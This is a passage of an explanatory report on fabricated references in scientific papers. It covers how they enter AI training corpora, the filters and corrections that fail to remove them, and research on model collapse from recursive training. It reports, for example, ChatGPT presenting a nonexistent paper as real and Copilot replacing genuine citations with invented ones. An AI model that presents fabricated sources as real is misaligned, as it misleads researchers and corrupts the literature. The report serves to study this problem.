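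The *PNAS* case also supports the opposite view. The authors said they had a list of PubMed numbers and asked Copilot to turn it into formatted references. If so, they started with genuine sources and the tool replaced them. Something similar may have happened with a 2025 article in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reports that five of its 17 references did not appear to exist. An author said they had asked ChatGPT to make sure the references contained no mistakes. An author with flawless data could end up with fabricated references in the same way.

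Known cases are also a biased sample. Editors who find a false reference examine the rest of the paper more closely, so they will find other problems there more often than in papers nobody has questioned. The only relevant measurement is in *OpenBioRQ*, which found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and whether the rest of a model's answer was well grounded. However, it tested chatbot answers rather than articles, and the paper notes that failing to detect a link does not show that the two are independent.

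Even a strong link would not be enough to estimate a total. Let f be the share of papers with a fabricated reference, g the share of those that also have invented data, and h the share of papers with invented data that have a fabricated reference. Papers with both problems make up f × g of the whole, so

share of papers with invented data = f × g / h

The *Nature* analysis puts f at a minimum of 1.6%. If f is 1.6%, g is 20%, and half of the papers with invented data also have a fabricated reference, then 0.64% of papers have invented data. If only one in twenty of them has a fabricated reference, the share is 6.4%. Investigating papers with fabricated references can reveal g but not h, because it leaves out papers whose references are clean.

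A study of the link would therefore need both groups. Researchers could draw a random sample of papers with confirmed fabricated references and match each to a paper without any, from the same journal, month and article type and with a reference list of similar length. They would then request the raw data for every paper and give it to analysts who had not seen the reference lists. Authors who did not share their data would need their own category, since those with invented data have the most reason to withhold it. It would also help to separate references that are recognisable corruptions of a real work from those with no apparent original. If formatting tools cause most of the corrupted references, only those with no apparent original should be more common in papers with invented data.

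Suppose that 6% of papers with fabricated references contain invented data, compared with 2% of other papers. A study with about 370 papers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if every author supplied usable data. Such a result would justify checking papers with fabricated references first. But with f at 1.6%, they would account for fewer than 5% of all papers with invented data, because the other 98.4% of the literature would contain the rest. To find out how much of the invented data came from AI, the researchers would also have to measure the rate in papers from before 2022.

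## How published fabrications reach training corpora

A fabricated reference can affect a later model only if it enters that model's *training corpus*, the body of text from which the model learns. It must first get past moderators, reviewers and editors, and then past the programs that collect and clean the text. Researchers have measured how many fabrications get through at some of these points, but have only rough guesses for the others.

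### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's moderators, with help from automated screening, decide whether a submission belongs on the server, but they do not systematically audit reference lists. That helps explain why, by the estimate of Zhao and colleagues, 78.8% of fabricated references get past them. Moderation still did better than chance. If the 4.5-fold gap in fabrication rates between rejected and accepted manuscripts held throughout, rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of the submitted references but 21% of the fabricated ones. Manuscripts with invented references probably tend to have other faults that moderators notice.

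Journals removed an even smaller share of the fabricated references in the bioRxiv preprints they published, leaving 85.3% in place. This rate shouldn't be multiplied by arXiv's 78.8% because the two rates come from different manuscripts. A preprint stays online even if a journal rejects it, so a crawler can still collect it. A fabricated reference that gets through review appears in both the preprint and the article.

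Choosing influential journals would not help a corpus builder much in avoiding fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues sorted the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The rate of fabricated references was markedly higher in the lowest group and markedly lower in the highest, but across the eight groups in between it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% of references with no clear trend.

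### How a nonexistent work gets an index entry

Someone who looks up a fabricated reference in Google Scholar may find an entry for it, as the librarian aarontay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to works it already holds. If it finds no match, it can create an entry from the reference, labeled "CITATION" and usually without a link or an abstract. These entries are useful for real works that exist only in print, but entries for nonexistent works look the same and collect citations the same way. aarontay suspects that several papers have to cite a title before Google Scholar creates an entry for it.

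One such entry, for a paper that two real researchers never wrote, had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so people may have created the reference by confusing real works. However, those papers came from such poor outlets that the dates could be false. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, the output described it as real and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found the social media post that had exposed it.

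These entries also weaken audits that use Google Scholar as a final check. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of references it lists only because they appear in other papers' bibliographies has risen steeply since 2024, so the same audit would miss more fabrications if repeated in a few years.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear safer because they don't create entries for references they cannot match. But if their matching is too loose, they can attach a garbled reference to a real paper with a similar title, giving that paper a false citation.

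A fabricated paper can also get a genuine identifier. The Zenodo records that Brzozowski and Chung found had them. Semantic Scholar had not indexed those records, but it listed two papers by "Elara Voss", a name that GPT models favour for fictional people, and one of these had a valid DOI. The two journals named in the Zenodo records have working websites, and at least one of the serial numbers displayed there belongs to a real Chinese journal. A citation to one of these fabricated papers would not count as a fabricated reference, because the document exists.

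### How papers get into a corpus

Most AI companies do not disclose what they train their models on. *Institutional Books* (2026), a paper describing a text-cleaning pipeline, notes that even the developers of downloadable models such as LLaMA, Mistral and Kimi reveal little about their training data. Some publishers license their archives to AI companies, but outsiders cannot inspect those collections. The few corpora that their builders have documented are therefore the best available guide to what training data contains.

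*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training corpus of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpus contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and another 0.86% from arXiv. The web pages come from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. The institute's crawler searched for PDFs starting from academic sites and paper repositories and did not bypass paywalls, so it could collect preprints and open-access articles most easily. The largest audits found fabricated references in these same kinds of paper.

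Other builders download papers in bulk. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus that includes openly licensed papers from arXiv and PubMed Central, the abstract of every arXiv submission, and part of peS2o, a large collection of academic papers. One article can therefore enter a corpus several times, for example as a preprint, a journal article and a PDF on a university website. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset built from 26 crawls of German academic websites, 84.9 million captured PDFs yielded 10.6 million distinct texts, and 58% of those texts appeared in more than one crawl.

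These corpora are too old to contain most of the fabricated references that the audits counted. The steepest rise in fabricated references began only in mid-2024, while Olmo 3's web pages and PDFs stop in December 2024, its arXiv papers stop in April 2023, and the version of peS2o in the Common Pile ends in October 2024. Researchers can use the documented corpora to study how builders treat papers, but not to determine how many fabrications the newest models were trained on.

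### What the filters remove

The builders of Olmo 3 discarded more than half of the PDFs they had collected.

| Step | PDFs remaining |
|---|---|
| Unique PDFs collected | 238 million |
| After language and spam filters and text extraction | 160 million |
| After removing near-duplicates | 156 million |
| After removing documents with private information | 148 million |
| After removing remaining non-English texts and those with too many tables or numbers | 108 million |

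None of these steps checks whether a cited work exists. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes another scientific corpus, whose filters remove very small files and garbled or non-English text. A fluent English paper with an invented reference passes such filters as easily as an accurate one.

Deduplication removes copies of a document, but it leaves a fabricated reference that appears in several different papers. Olmo 3's web pipeline also deletes repeated passages within and across pages, but only if they are at least 500 bytes long, and a single reference is usually shorter. Near-duplicate removal could occasionally drop an original article and keep its corrected version, since the two differ by only a few words. For web pages, Olmo 3's builders kept the most recently crawled copy, which would be the corrected one if the crawler had returned after the correction.

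Whether the corpus keeps reference lists matters much more. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 3,001 papers in peS2o and found a references section in only three. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes a pipeline that deliberately strips references and web addresses from biomedical papers. A corpus built this way contains very few fabricated references, even if the literature has many.

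Removing a paper's reference list from a corpus leaves in the sentences that relied on it. If an author writes that a drug halved mortality and cites a trial that never took place, the claim stays in the corpus, but the reference that a program could have checked is gone.

Olmo 3's builders replaced peS2o with text extracted from whole PDFs. They mention removing web addresses but not reference lists, so fabricated references probably survive much more often in this text than in peS2o.

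### Corrections and retractions

By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit. Even when a journal corrects a reference, a corpus may keep the earlier text. A crawler that saved the dental article before March 2026 would have stored the uncorrected reference.

Gracia measured this problem for European Union laws, whose official corrections are published as separate documents. In a legal training dataset, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) remained in their original form. He revised his search rule after it failed a first check, and an AI model did most of the reading, but moderate mistakes would not change the finding that most errors remained. The rate for journal articles could be lower, because many publishers update the online article as well as issuing a notice.

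Retracted papers also remain in training corpora. Gracia searched peS2o for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them, or roughly a third. The share was 48% in health and biology. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, the corpus contained no mention of the retraction. Most of these papers predate ChatGPT, and only 7% of the retraction notices cited falsified or fabricated data, so the count is weak evidence of how much AI-fabricated content corpora contain. It does show that corpus builders were not using retraction notices effectively, even though the information is easy to get. In another of Gracia's samples, OpenAlex flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers.

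The resulting models seem poor at identifying retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of responses said that the article had not been retracted. Retraction notices missing from the training data could explain this, but a model can also fail to retrieve information from a notice it was trained on.

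### Multiplying the factors

The number of times a model encounters a fabricated reference from one year's literature is a product:

encounters = fabrications published × share left uncorrected × share collected × share surviving filters × times repeated

The table gives a low and a high value for each factor.

| Factor | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | 146,932 | 146,932 | Estimated from the excess in four archives |
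| Left uncorrected | 98.4% | 98.4% | Measured for papers in the *Lancet* audit |
| Collected | 32% | 100% | Low value measured for retracted papers in peS2o; high value a guess |
| Surviving filters | 0.1% | 100% | Low value measured for reference lists in peS2o; high value a guess |
| Times repeated | 1 | 7 | Based on documented Olmo models; a guess for others |

The low values give about 46 encounters and the high values about a million. Most of that range comes from the filters, especially whether the builder keeps reference lists.

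Repetition of text during training matters less. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 models made 1 to 1.5 passes through their main corpus, depending on model size. Olmo 3's builders started with 21.4 billion tokens from arXiv and used 50.8 billion in training, so the average arXiv token appeared about 2.4 times. They used the academic PDFs less than once on average, and avoided repeating any type of text more than about four to seven times.

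Suppose that nobody corrects any of the 146,932 references, that a corpus includes each one once, and that each takes 40 tokens. Together they would come to 5.9 million tokens, which is 0.00004% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, or four tokens in every ten million. With the high values from the table, the share would be about 0.0003%. It would still be tiny if the estimate of published fabrications were ten times too low.

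Fabricated references may be more common in the freely available papers that crawlers collect most easily, which would raise the share collected. The published total also includes some references twice, once from a preprint and once from the article. The problem looks smaller as a share of all tokens than as a share of references. In PubMed Central, an estimated 0.27% of references were fabricated in August 2025, thousands of times higher than the 0.00004% share of tokens. A model learns which papers exist mainly from text about papers, so the trillions of other tokens do little to correct a false record.

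### AI-assisted text in the same corpora

AI-assisted text is far more common than fabricated references. By the end of 2025, an estimated 89% of biomedical papers and about 40% of randomly chosen passages contained some. A million papers of 6,000 tokens each would therefore include about 2.4 billion tokens of AI-assisted text, most of which may be accurate. That is about 400 times as many tokens as all the fabricated references in the illustration.

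The web supplies even more. The estimates below differ mainly because they count different pages.

| Source | Pages counted | Share AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
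| Graphite | New English articles since early 2025 | About half |

The marketing company Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the share of new articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release, then levelled off at around half. The AI-generated share of all existing pages can keep rising after that, because new pages gradually outnumber old ones.

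It is harder to explain why two studies of English pages in the same summer found AI-written shares of 10% and 33%. Both used Common Crawl and the free version of the Pangram detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, without correcting for its errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* combined two detectors for English pages and corrected for false positives and misses.

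Correcting for detector errors does not seem to be enough to raise Pew's 10% to 33%. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also caught 72.5% of AI-written pages, the rate in the other study's tests on fully machine-written English, the corrected share would be (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.725 − 0.01), or about 13%. To reach 33%, it would have to catch only 28% of them. This is possible if Pew set a stricter threshold and many pages are only lightly edited. The other study's detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, which suggests that its threshold was looser.

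Estimates for other languages are even less certain. In tests on text from models dating from around 2023, the free detector caught only 36% of non-English machine text. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that the test sets did not cover. The detector also flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language, apparently often because of website templates. The study corrects for this, but the correction is larger than its final estimate of 20% for mixed-language pages.

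Academic websites contain less AI-assisted text than commercial ones. The study estimates 6% for .edu pages and 30% for .com pages, while Pew's uncorrected figures are about 1% and 10%. These figures are compatible with the high rates in biomedical papers, because both studies looked at ordinary web pages and universities host only a small part of the journal literature.

Olmo 3 was probably trained on a smaller share of AI-assisted web text than the newest models are. The study's growth rate implies that about 11% of web pages contained such text in January 2025, just after Olmo 3's last crawl. Its corpus combines 104 crawls, many of them older. But its quality filter may have raised the share. The builders trained that filter partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text, so it may give higher scores to pages that resemble a chatbot's answers.

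### Screening a corpus before training

A builder could try to remove machine-written text before training. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for doing this without knowing which model wrote the text. It combines three measurements: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Machine text tends to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. The score is the distance between a collection's measurements f and their average μ in human text from before language models:

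score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here Σ describes how much each measurement varies in human text and how the measurements vary together, so that two overlapping signals are not counted twice.

In a small test, the score ranked collections well by how much repetitive artificial text they contained, with a correlation of 0.93. Vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. The researchers had written the artificial text by hand from templates, which made its narrow vocabulary easy to spot, so the test provides little evidence of how the score would perform on fluent text from a modern model.

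A simple method of setting the threshold was meant to flag 5% of clean collections, but it flagged 21% of those made of encyclopedic, legal or clinical text. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of clean text brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in every category. Most of these samples were generated from templates, and none included writing by non-native English speakers, which earlier detectors often wrongly flagged.

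Myakala and colleagues then tested whether removing the highest-scoring text makes a model more accurate. They mixed statements of eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% artificial text, trained a small model on it and asked it for the facts. The artificial text caused almost no loss of accuracy, although they had expected it to make the model worse and the screening to repair the damage. Without any screening, the model recalled all eight facts when the artificial text came from templates, and seven when it came from another language model.

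This null result is weak evidence that contamination is harmless, because the collection had only 37 short documents and the facts appeared often enough in training for the model to memorise them despite the artificial text. The test did show a risk of screening out too much. Recall stayed the same until the researchers had removed 60% of the documents, but at 75% it fell to six facts in one version and five in the other, because the screening had begun to delete documents that contained the facts. A builder who doesn't know how much of a corpus is artificial could easily go past that point.

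Processing time is another obstacle. Computing the full score took between 3,700 and 7,000 hours per billion tokens on a single processor core, without any optimisation. At that rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take at least 55 million hours of processor time. Running the three small models only on borderline text cut the time by about 62%. Graphics processors would probably cut it much further, but the researchers had none to test.

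Even a cheap and accurate version would target something other than fabrications. To remove fabricated references, a corpus builder could instead delete every reference that has no match in OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar. The corpus would lose little, because Zhao and colleagues had failed to match only 1.54% of references before their final search in Google Scholar. Deleting a genuine reference by mistake would also do less harm than flagging one in an audit, because it accuses nobody of misconduct. Most of the genuine references lost would be to books, regional journals and other works that the indexes cover poorly. The claims that rested on the deleted references would remain in the corpus.

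## What repeated training on machine text does to models

As AI-assisted text builds up in training corpora, new models learn partly from the output of older ones. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality or variety that can follow when this happens over many generations. Some studies find that models deteriorate without limit, while others find that they barely change. The results differ partly because the studies make different assumptions about whether old human text stays in the corpus and whether new human text keeps arriving.

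### Resampling a bell curve

The simplest case uses numbers instead of text. A program draws M samples from a normal distribution with variance σ², fits a new normal distribution to them, throws the samples away, draws M new ones from the fit, and repeats.

The maximum-likelihood fit takes the variance to be the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, and the difference averages σ²/M. One round therefore gives

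expected variance = σ² − σ²/M = σ² × (1 − 1/M)

and t rounds give

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/M)ᵗ

With M = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366), so the standard deviation is 61% of its original value. If the centre has not moved, the share of samples more than one original standard deviation from it falls from 32% to 10%, while the share more than three original standard deviations away falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. Rare cases therefore disappear long before common ones. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the 100 rounds.

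Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias, and the expected variance then stays constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance of a single run still shrinks to zero. The average stays constant only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. In the median run, about 36% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, compared with 13% with the maximum-likelihood fit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs matter more than averages because developers train only one series of models.

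Collapse in this example takes roughly M rounds, so it would be extremely slow with millions of samples. Suresh and colleagues found a similar pattern for words, where the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. If each round re-estimates word frequencies from a new sample of the same size, their formula gives a word that occurred once a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round and an 84% chance of being gone after ten. For a word that occurred 50 times, the chance after ten rounds is about 0.02%. A word that has disappeared cannot come back. Records of little-cited papers are also rarely repeated, so they face a similar risk.

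### The 2024 experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a language model. The researchers took OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the articles, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process.

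One study trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before, and measured their perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when none of the original text was kept, but the models got only slightly worse when a random 10% of the original data was mixed into every round.

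Over the generations, the models produced more text that the first model rated as highly probable, as expected if rare cases were disappearing. But they also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced. The first model was already weak. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, it described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". For the same prompt, the next generation placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the fifth wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

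Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three kinds of error. Finite samples miss rare cases. A model may also be too simple to represent the real distribution, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit even with unlimited data. Their theory covers models that are each trained only on the output of the one before it.

### Adding machine text without removing the old text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet doesn't delete the old. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new dataset of the same size. When this replaced the previous dataset, error on the original stories rose with every round. When the researchers added it to everything they already had, error stayed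 the same or fell. (The "real" stories in this experiment were themselves the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

The accumulating datasets were also larger, so the researchers ran a control in which machine text replaced the old data but the dataset grew at the same rate. Error still rose, though more slowly. It rose faster when the models sampled more conservatively, which suggests that Shumailov and colleagues may have sped up the loss of rare text by generating with beam search, which favors high-probability continuations.

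Linear regression shows why keeping the old data helps. Suppose the true relationship between inputs and outputs is a set of coefficients w. In each round, the current fit generates new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh random noise. Let u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on be the errors that each round's noise would cause in a fit to that round alone. If new data replace old data, the errors add up:

fit after n rounds = w + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

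If the data accumulate, each fit is the average of what all the batches would give separately. The first batch gives w + u₁. The second comes from that fit, so it gives w + u₁ + u₂, and the average of the two is w + u₁ + u₂/2. Continuing this way gives

fit after n rounds = w + u₁ + u₂/2 + u₃/3 + … + uₙ/n

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add. If each has an expected square of v, then

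error with replacement = v × n

error with accumulation = v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < v × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 × v

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times as large as in the first round if machine data replaces the old data each time, but 1.64 times as large if machine data is added to the old data. In a control where machine data replaces the old data but the dataset keeps growing, the error increases with the logarithm of the number of rounds. More machine data therefore slows the increase, but the error has a limit only when the old data is kept.

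The same is true of the bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that if the first 100 samples are real and nothing is thrown away, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, however many generated samples the program adds. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, showed that individual runs in both examples collapse unless the data are kept or the amount of data grows fast enough.

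The limit doesn't guarantee that every kind of model is safe. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on a growing set of face pictures, error still rose, though slowly, and the generated faces lost minor features such as glasses.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

A limit on the damage is not the same as progress. Developers collect more text because they expect error to keep falling, and Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that a fixed share of machine data can stop this. In their regression model, the machine-generated outputs come from slightly wrong coefficients. If n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise, p the machine-made share and c² the size of the machine data's error, then

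error ≈ σ² × d / n + p² × c²

Only the first term shrinks as n grows. The figures here assume d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, which the paper classes as very low quality. With a machine-made share of 10%, going from 10,000 to a million examples only cuts the error from about 0.02 to 0.01, and adding more examples can't reduce it much further. With a share of 1%, the same increase cuts the error from about 0.01 to 0.0002. The often-repeated finding that 1% of machine data can cause collapse is correct in this model, but with these values the 1% only becomes the main source of error beyond about a million examples.

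In tests on handwritten digits, the gains from more data leveled off. In tests on children's stories with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, machine text slowed the gains, but the researchers did not observe the plateau they expected. Giving machine data less weight does not solve the problem in their mathematical model, because the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to discarding the machine data.

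This result is compatible with the accumulation result. In the regression example of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the generating model learned from the same data, so its errors shrink as each round's dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that c² stays the same however much data there is. Only errors that persist and point in the same direction survive averaging, so the practical question is whether machine text contains them.

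### One name for several failures

The two groups also mean different things by "collapse". *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), an essay by some of the researchers behind the accumulation result, reviews 28 papers and finds eight definitions. Some define collapse as a rise in error on real data, which may be any rise, a drastic one or one without limit. Others define it as a change in the output, which may lose variance, rare cases or whole categories, or begin to include things that never occur in real data. By another definition, a model has collapsed if extra data helps it less than it should.

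The same results can therefore support opposite conclusions. An image model's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The team that trained it called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the bell-curve theorem of Shumailov and colleagues, the model moves further from the true distribution because its centre drifts, not because it loses the tails.

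"Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think" (Schaeffer et al., 2025) concludes that the most alarming scenarios are readily avoidable. Most of them assume that developers discard all earlier data each time they train a new model. The paper still treats the loss of rare cases as a real threat. This loss is easy to miss because a model's average error can look fine while the model gets worse at unusual material.

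### What new human data adds

Neither the replacement nor the accumulation experiments included any new information from the world after the first round. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, proved that without it, later models can't reliably improve on the best use of the original data, even if every earlier dataset is kept. They then studied a simplified language model that estimates the probabilities of the next word. In each round it trains on a new dataset, of which a share α is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous model. If the datasets are large and all the same size, the error settles at about

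starting error / (1 − (1 − α)²)

If the dataset stays the same size each round, the error levels off at 1.3 times its starting value when half the text is human, 5.3 times when 10% is, and about 50 times when 1% is. If the datasets grow from round to round, any fixed share of human text eventually brings the error down to zero. In a test with a small GPT-2-style model on film plots, training on machine text alone severely degraded the model, while models trained on mixtures that included real text stayed fairly stable or improved.

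Turgeman and Tirer reached a similar result for fitting a bell curve to accumulating data when the program cannot tell real samples from generated ones. Any fixed share of new real data is enough for the fit to converge on the true curve. The error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone if less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly if more than half is. At 90%, their model implies that halving the squared error of the mean takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much when all the data is real.

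Loose definitions of collapse help explain why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes small, fixed proportions of human data as insufficient while other papers prove that any proportion is enough. Under a loose definition, a model avoids collapse even if its error ends up 50 times too high or falls too slowly to matter.

| Study | Earlier data | New real data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, theory | Discarded | None | Variance shrinks to zero |
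| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, regression | Kept | None | Error stays within 1.64 times its first value |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One mixed dataset | Fixed share; machine errors do not shrink | Error stops falling |
| Bakshi and Chakraborty | Discarded | Fixed share; datasets grow | Error falls to zero |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Kept | Fixed share | Error falls to zero, slowly if over half is generated |

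### Models that train on one another

Text on the web comes from many models, so a developer's training data includes output from competitors' models as well as its own. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), Wu, Zhou and Su represent this as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from its output. They call a source stable if it never changes, like a body of human data or a model that its developer no longer updates. A group of models that learn only from one another, with no path from a stable source, will collapse, and so will any model that learns from that group directly or indirectly.

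In one example, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on human data plus output from one of them. The fourth collapses too, even if most of its data are human. But a model trained entirely on machine text is safe if that text comes from models connected only to stable sources.

These theorems assume that every arrow carries at least a fixed share of the data, that the datasets grow slowly if at all, and that rounds continue forever. "Collapse" means that a model's error grows without limit relative to what it would have been with the same amount of real data. A closed group seems unlikely among models trained on the open web, because they all have a path from human text. It could more easily arise among specialised models trained only on each other's output.

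Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, borrows a model of infectious disease. Contaminated models "infect" corpora with machine text, and contaminated corpora infect the models trained on them. Corpora recover through filtering, and models recover through retraining on clean text. Contamination persists if the reproduction number R₀ is above 1:

R₀ = √(β_D × β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D) × (γ_M + μ_M)))

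The subscripts stand for data and models. β is the monthly rate of infection, γ is the rate of recovery, and μ is the rate at which old corpora or models go out of use. Wang's main scenario gives √(0.216 × 0.340 / (0.119 × 0.090)), or 2.62.

That figure rests mostly on assumptions. For example, Wang calculated the recovery rate for corpora by multiplying a detector's sensitivity (85%) by a guess that 12% of platforms use one. For the infection rate, Wang took the growth rate of AI text from six estimates of how much is online, then added the assumed rates of recovery and turnover. Any growth in AI text therefore counts as spreading infection, whether or not the text does harm. Wang says the numbers are illustrative and don't measure the real R₀.

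The paper's measurements come from a separate experiment with GPT-2. In each of seven rounds, Wang trained a fresh copy on a mixture of the previous copy's output and new real text, then measured its perplexity on real text. Perplexity started at about 33.5 on Wikipedia text and 33.7 on Shakespeare.

| Machine-made share | Final perplexity, Wikipedia | Final perplexity, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
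| 0% | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| 25% | 34.4 | Not tested |
| 50% | 35.9 | 37.6 |
| 75% | 38.6 | Not tested |
| 100% | 126.9 | 220.8 |

Keeping even a quarter of the training text real prevented most of the damage. With no real text, variety also fell sharply, as the share of distinct two-word sequences dropped from 0.68 to 0.38. Wang also tried drawing the machine text from five models instead of one. This reduced the increase in perplexity by about 2 points out of 88 when all the text was machine-made, and made no detectable difference when half was real. The experiment supports the view that the share of machine text matters most, but it doesn't test the epidemic equations.

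### Planned synthetic data

Developers also train on machine text deliberately, and this *synthetic data* can improve a model. They know which documents are synthetic, choose the model and the prompts, and can change the proportion if a test run goes badly. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, in a single round of training, machine rephrasings of existing text gave substantial benefits when mixed with natural text in the right proportion. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when most of the mixture was natural text. One plausible reason is that a rephrasing keeps the content of its source, whereas a passage written from scratch contains only what the generating model had already learned.

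Success with planned data is weak evidence that unplanned contamination is harmless, because someone who collects papers from the web doesn't know which passages a model wrote, what prompt produced them or whether anyone checked them. Myakala and colleagues note that the earlier experiments on collapse don't show what to do with an unlabelled corpus.

### Which setting resembles scientific text

The replacement experiments resemble the scientific literature least, because papers from before 2022 stay available and corpora such as Olmo 3's include many older web crawls. New papers also report experiments, patients and observations that no earlier model had seen. The models of Turgeman and Tirer and of Bakshi and Chakraborty are the closest match, since in them real data keep arriving, mixed with machine-generated data and not labelled as real. Judging by their results, a general breakdown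 of models trained on scientific text is unlikely.

Those models treat each sample as either real or generated, but an AI-assisted paper can be both. When a language model polishes a report of a new clinical trial, the wording is partly machine-made, while the results still come from the trial. The machine-made share is therefore much higher for style than for content. In biomedical papers, for example, AI-assisted passages are common but fabricated references are rare. If the theory applies to text at all, variety of expression should decline first.

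Authors discard bad drafts and correct mistakes, which makes the generated text better than the raw output in the experiments and lowers c² in the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues. But this removes only errors that people notice, and peer reviewers miss most fabricated references. More data also cannot average out errors that many models share. The tendency of fabricated references to credit already prominent researchers may be one of these errors.

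Filtering out AI-assisted text would help less with papers than these theories suggest. Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for how a detector changes the mix of human and AI-assisted text. If humans wrote 60% of the passages and a detector keeps them all but misses 36% of the AI-assisted ones, as Pangram did with AI-improved abstracts, the human share rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.36), or 81%. But the deleted passages would include real new findings. Removing every paper with some sign of AI assistance would be far worse, because a model trained on the rest would miss most recent biomedical research.

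No experiment has yet tested these predictions on scientific papers over several generations of large models. Shumailov, Gerstgrasser, Dohmatob, Wang and their colleagues trained language models with at most 204 million parameters, mainly on encyclopedia articles, children's stories and Shakespeare. A useful test would separately track rare material, such as little-cited papers and unusual findings, because a model could lose this material while its average perplexity stayed flat.

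## Whether later models repeat published fabrications

Experiments on model collapse measure average quality, which can stay the same while a model repeats particular falsehoods. A later model may repeat a published fabrication that it memorised in training, or a chatbot with web search may find one while answering and present it as real. Correcting the journal article does not change what a model has already memorised. A search can find a fabrication soon after it appears online, but it can also find the correction.

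A model can also produce a published fabrication that was not in its training data. Fabricated references are plausible continuations of the surrounding text, so a second model may generate a similar one independently. Any test for memorisation has to allow for such matches.

### A test of 26 models

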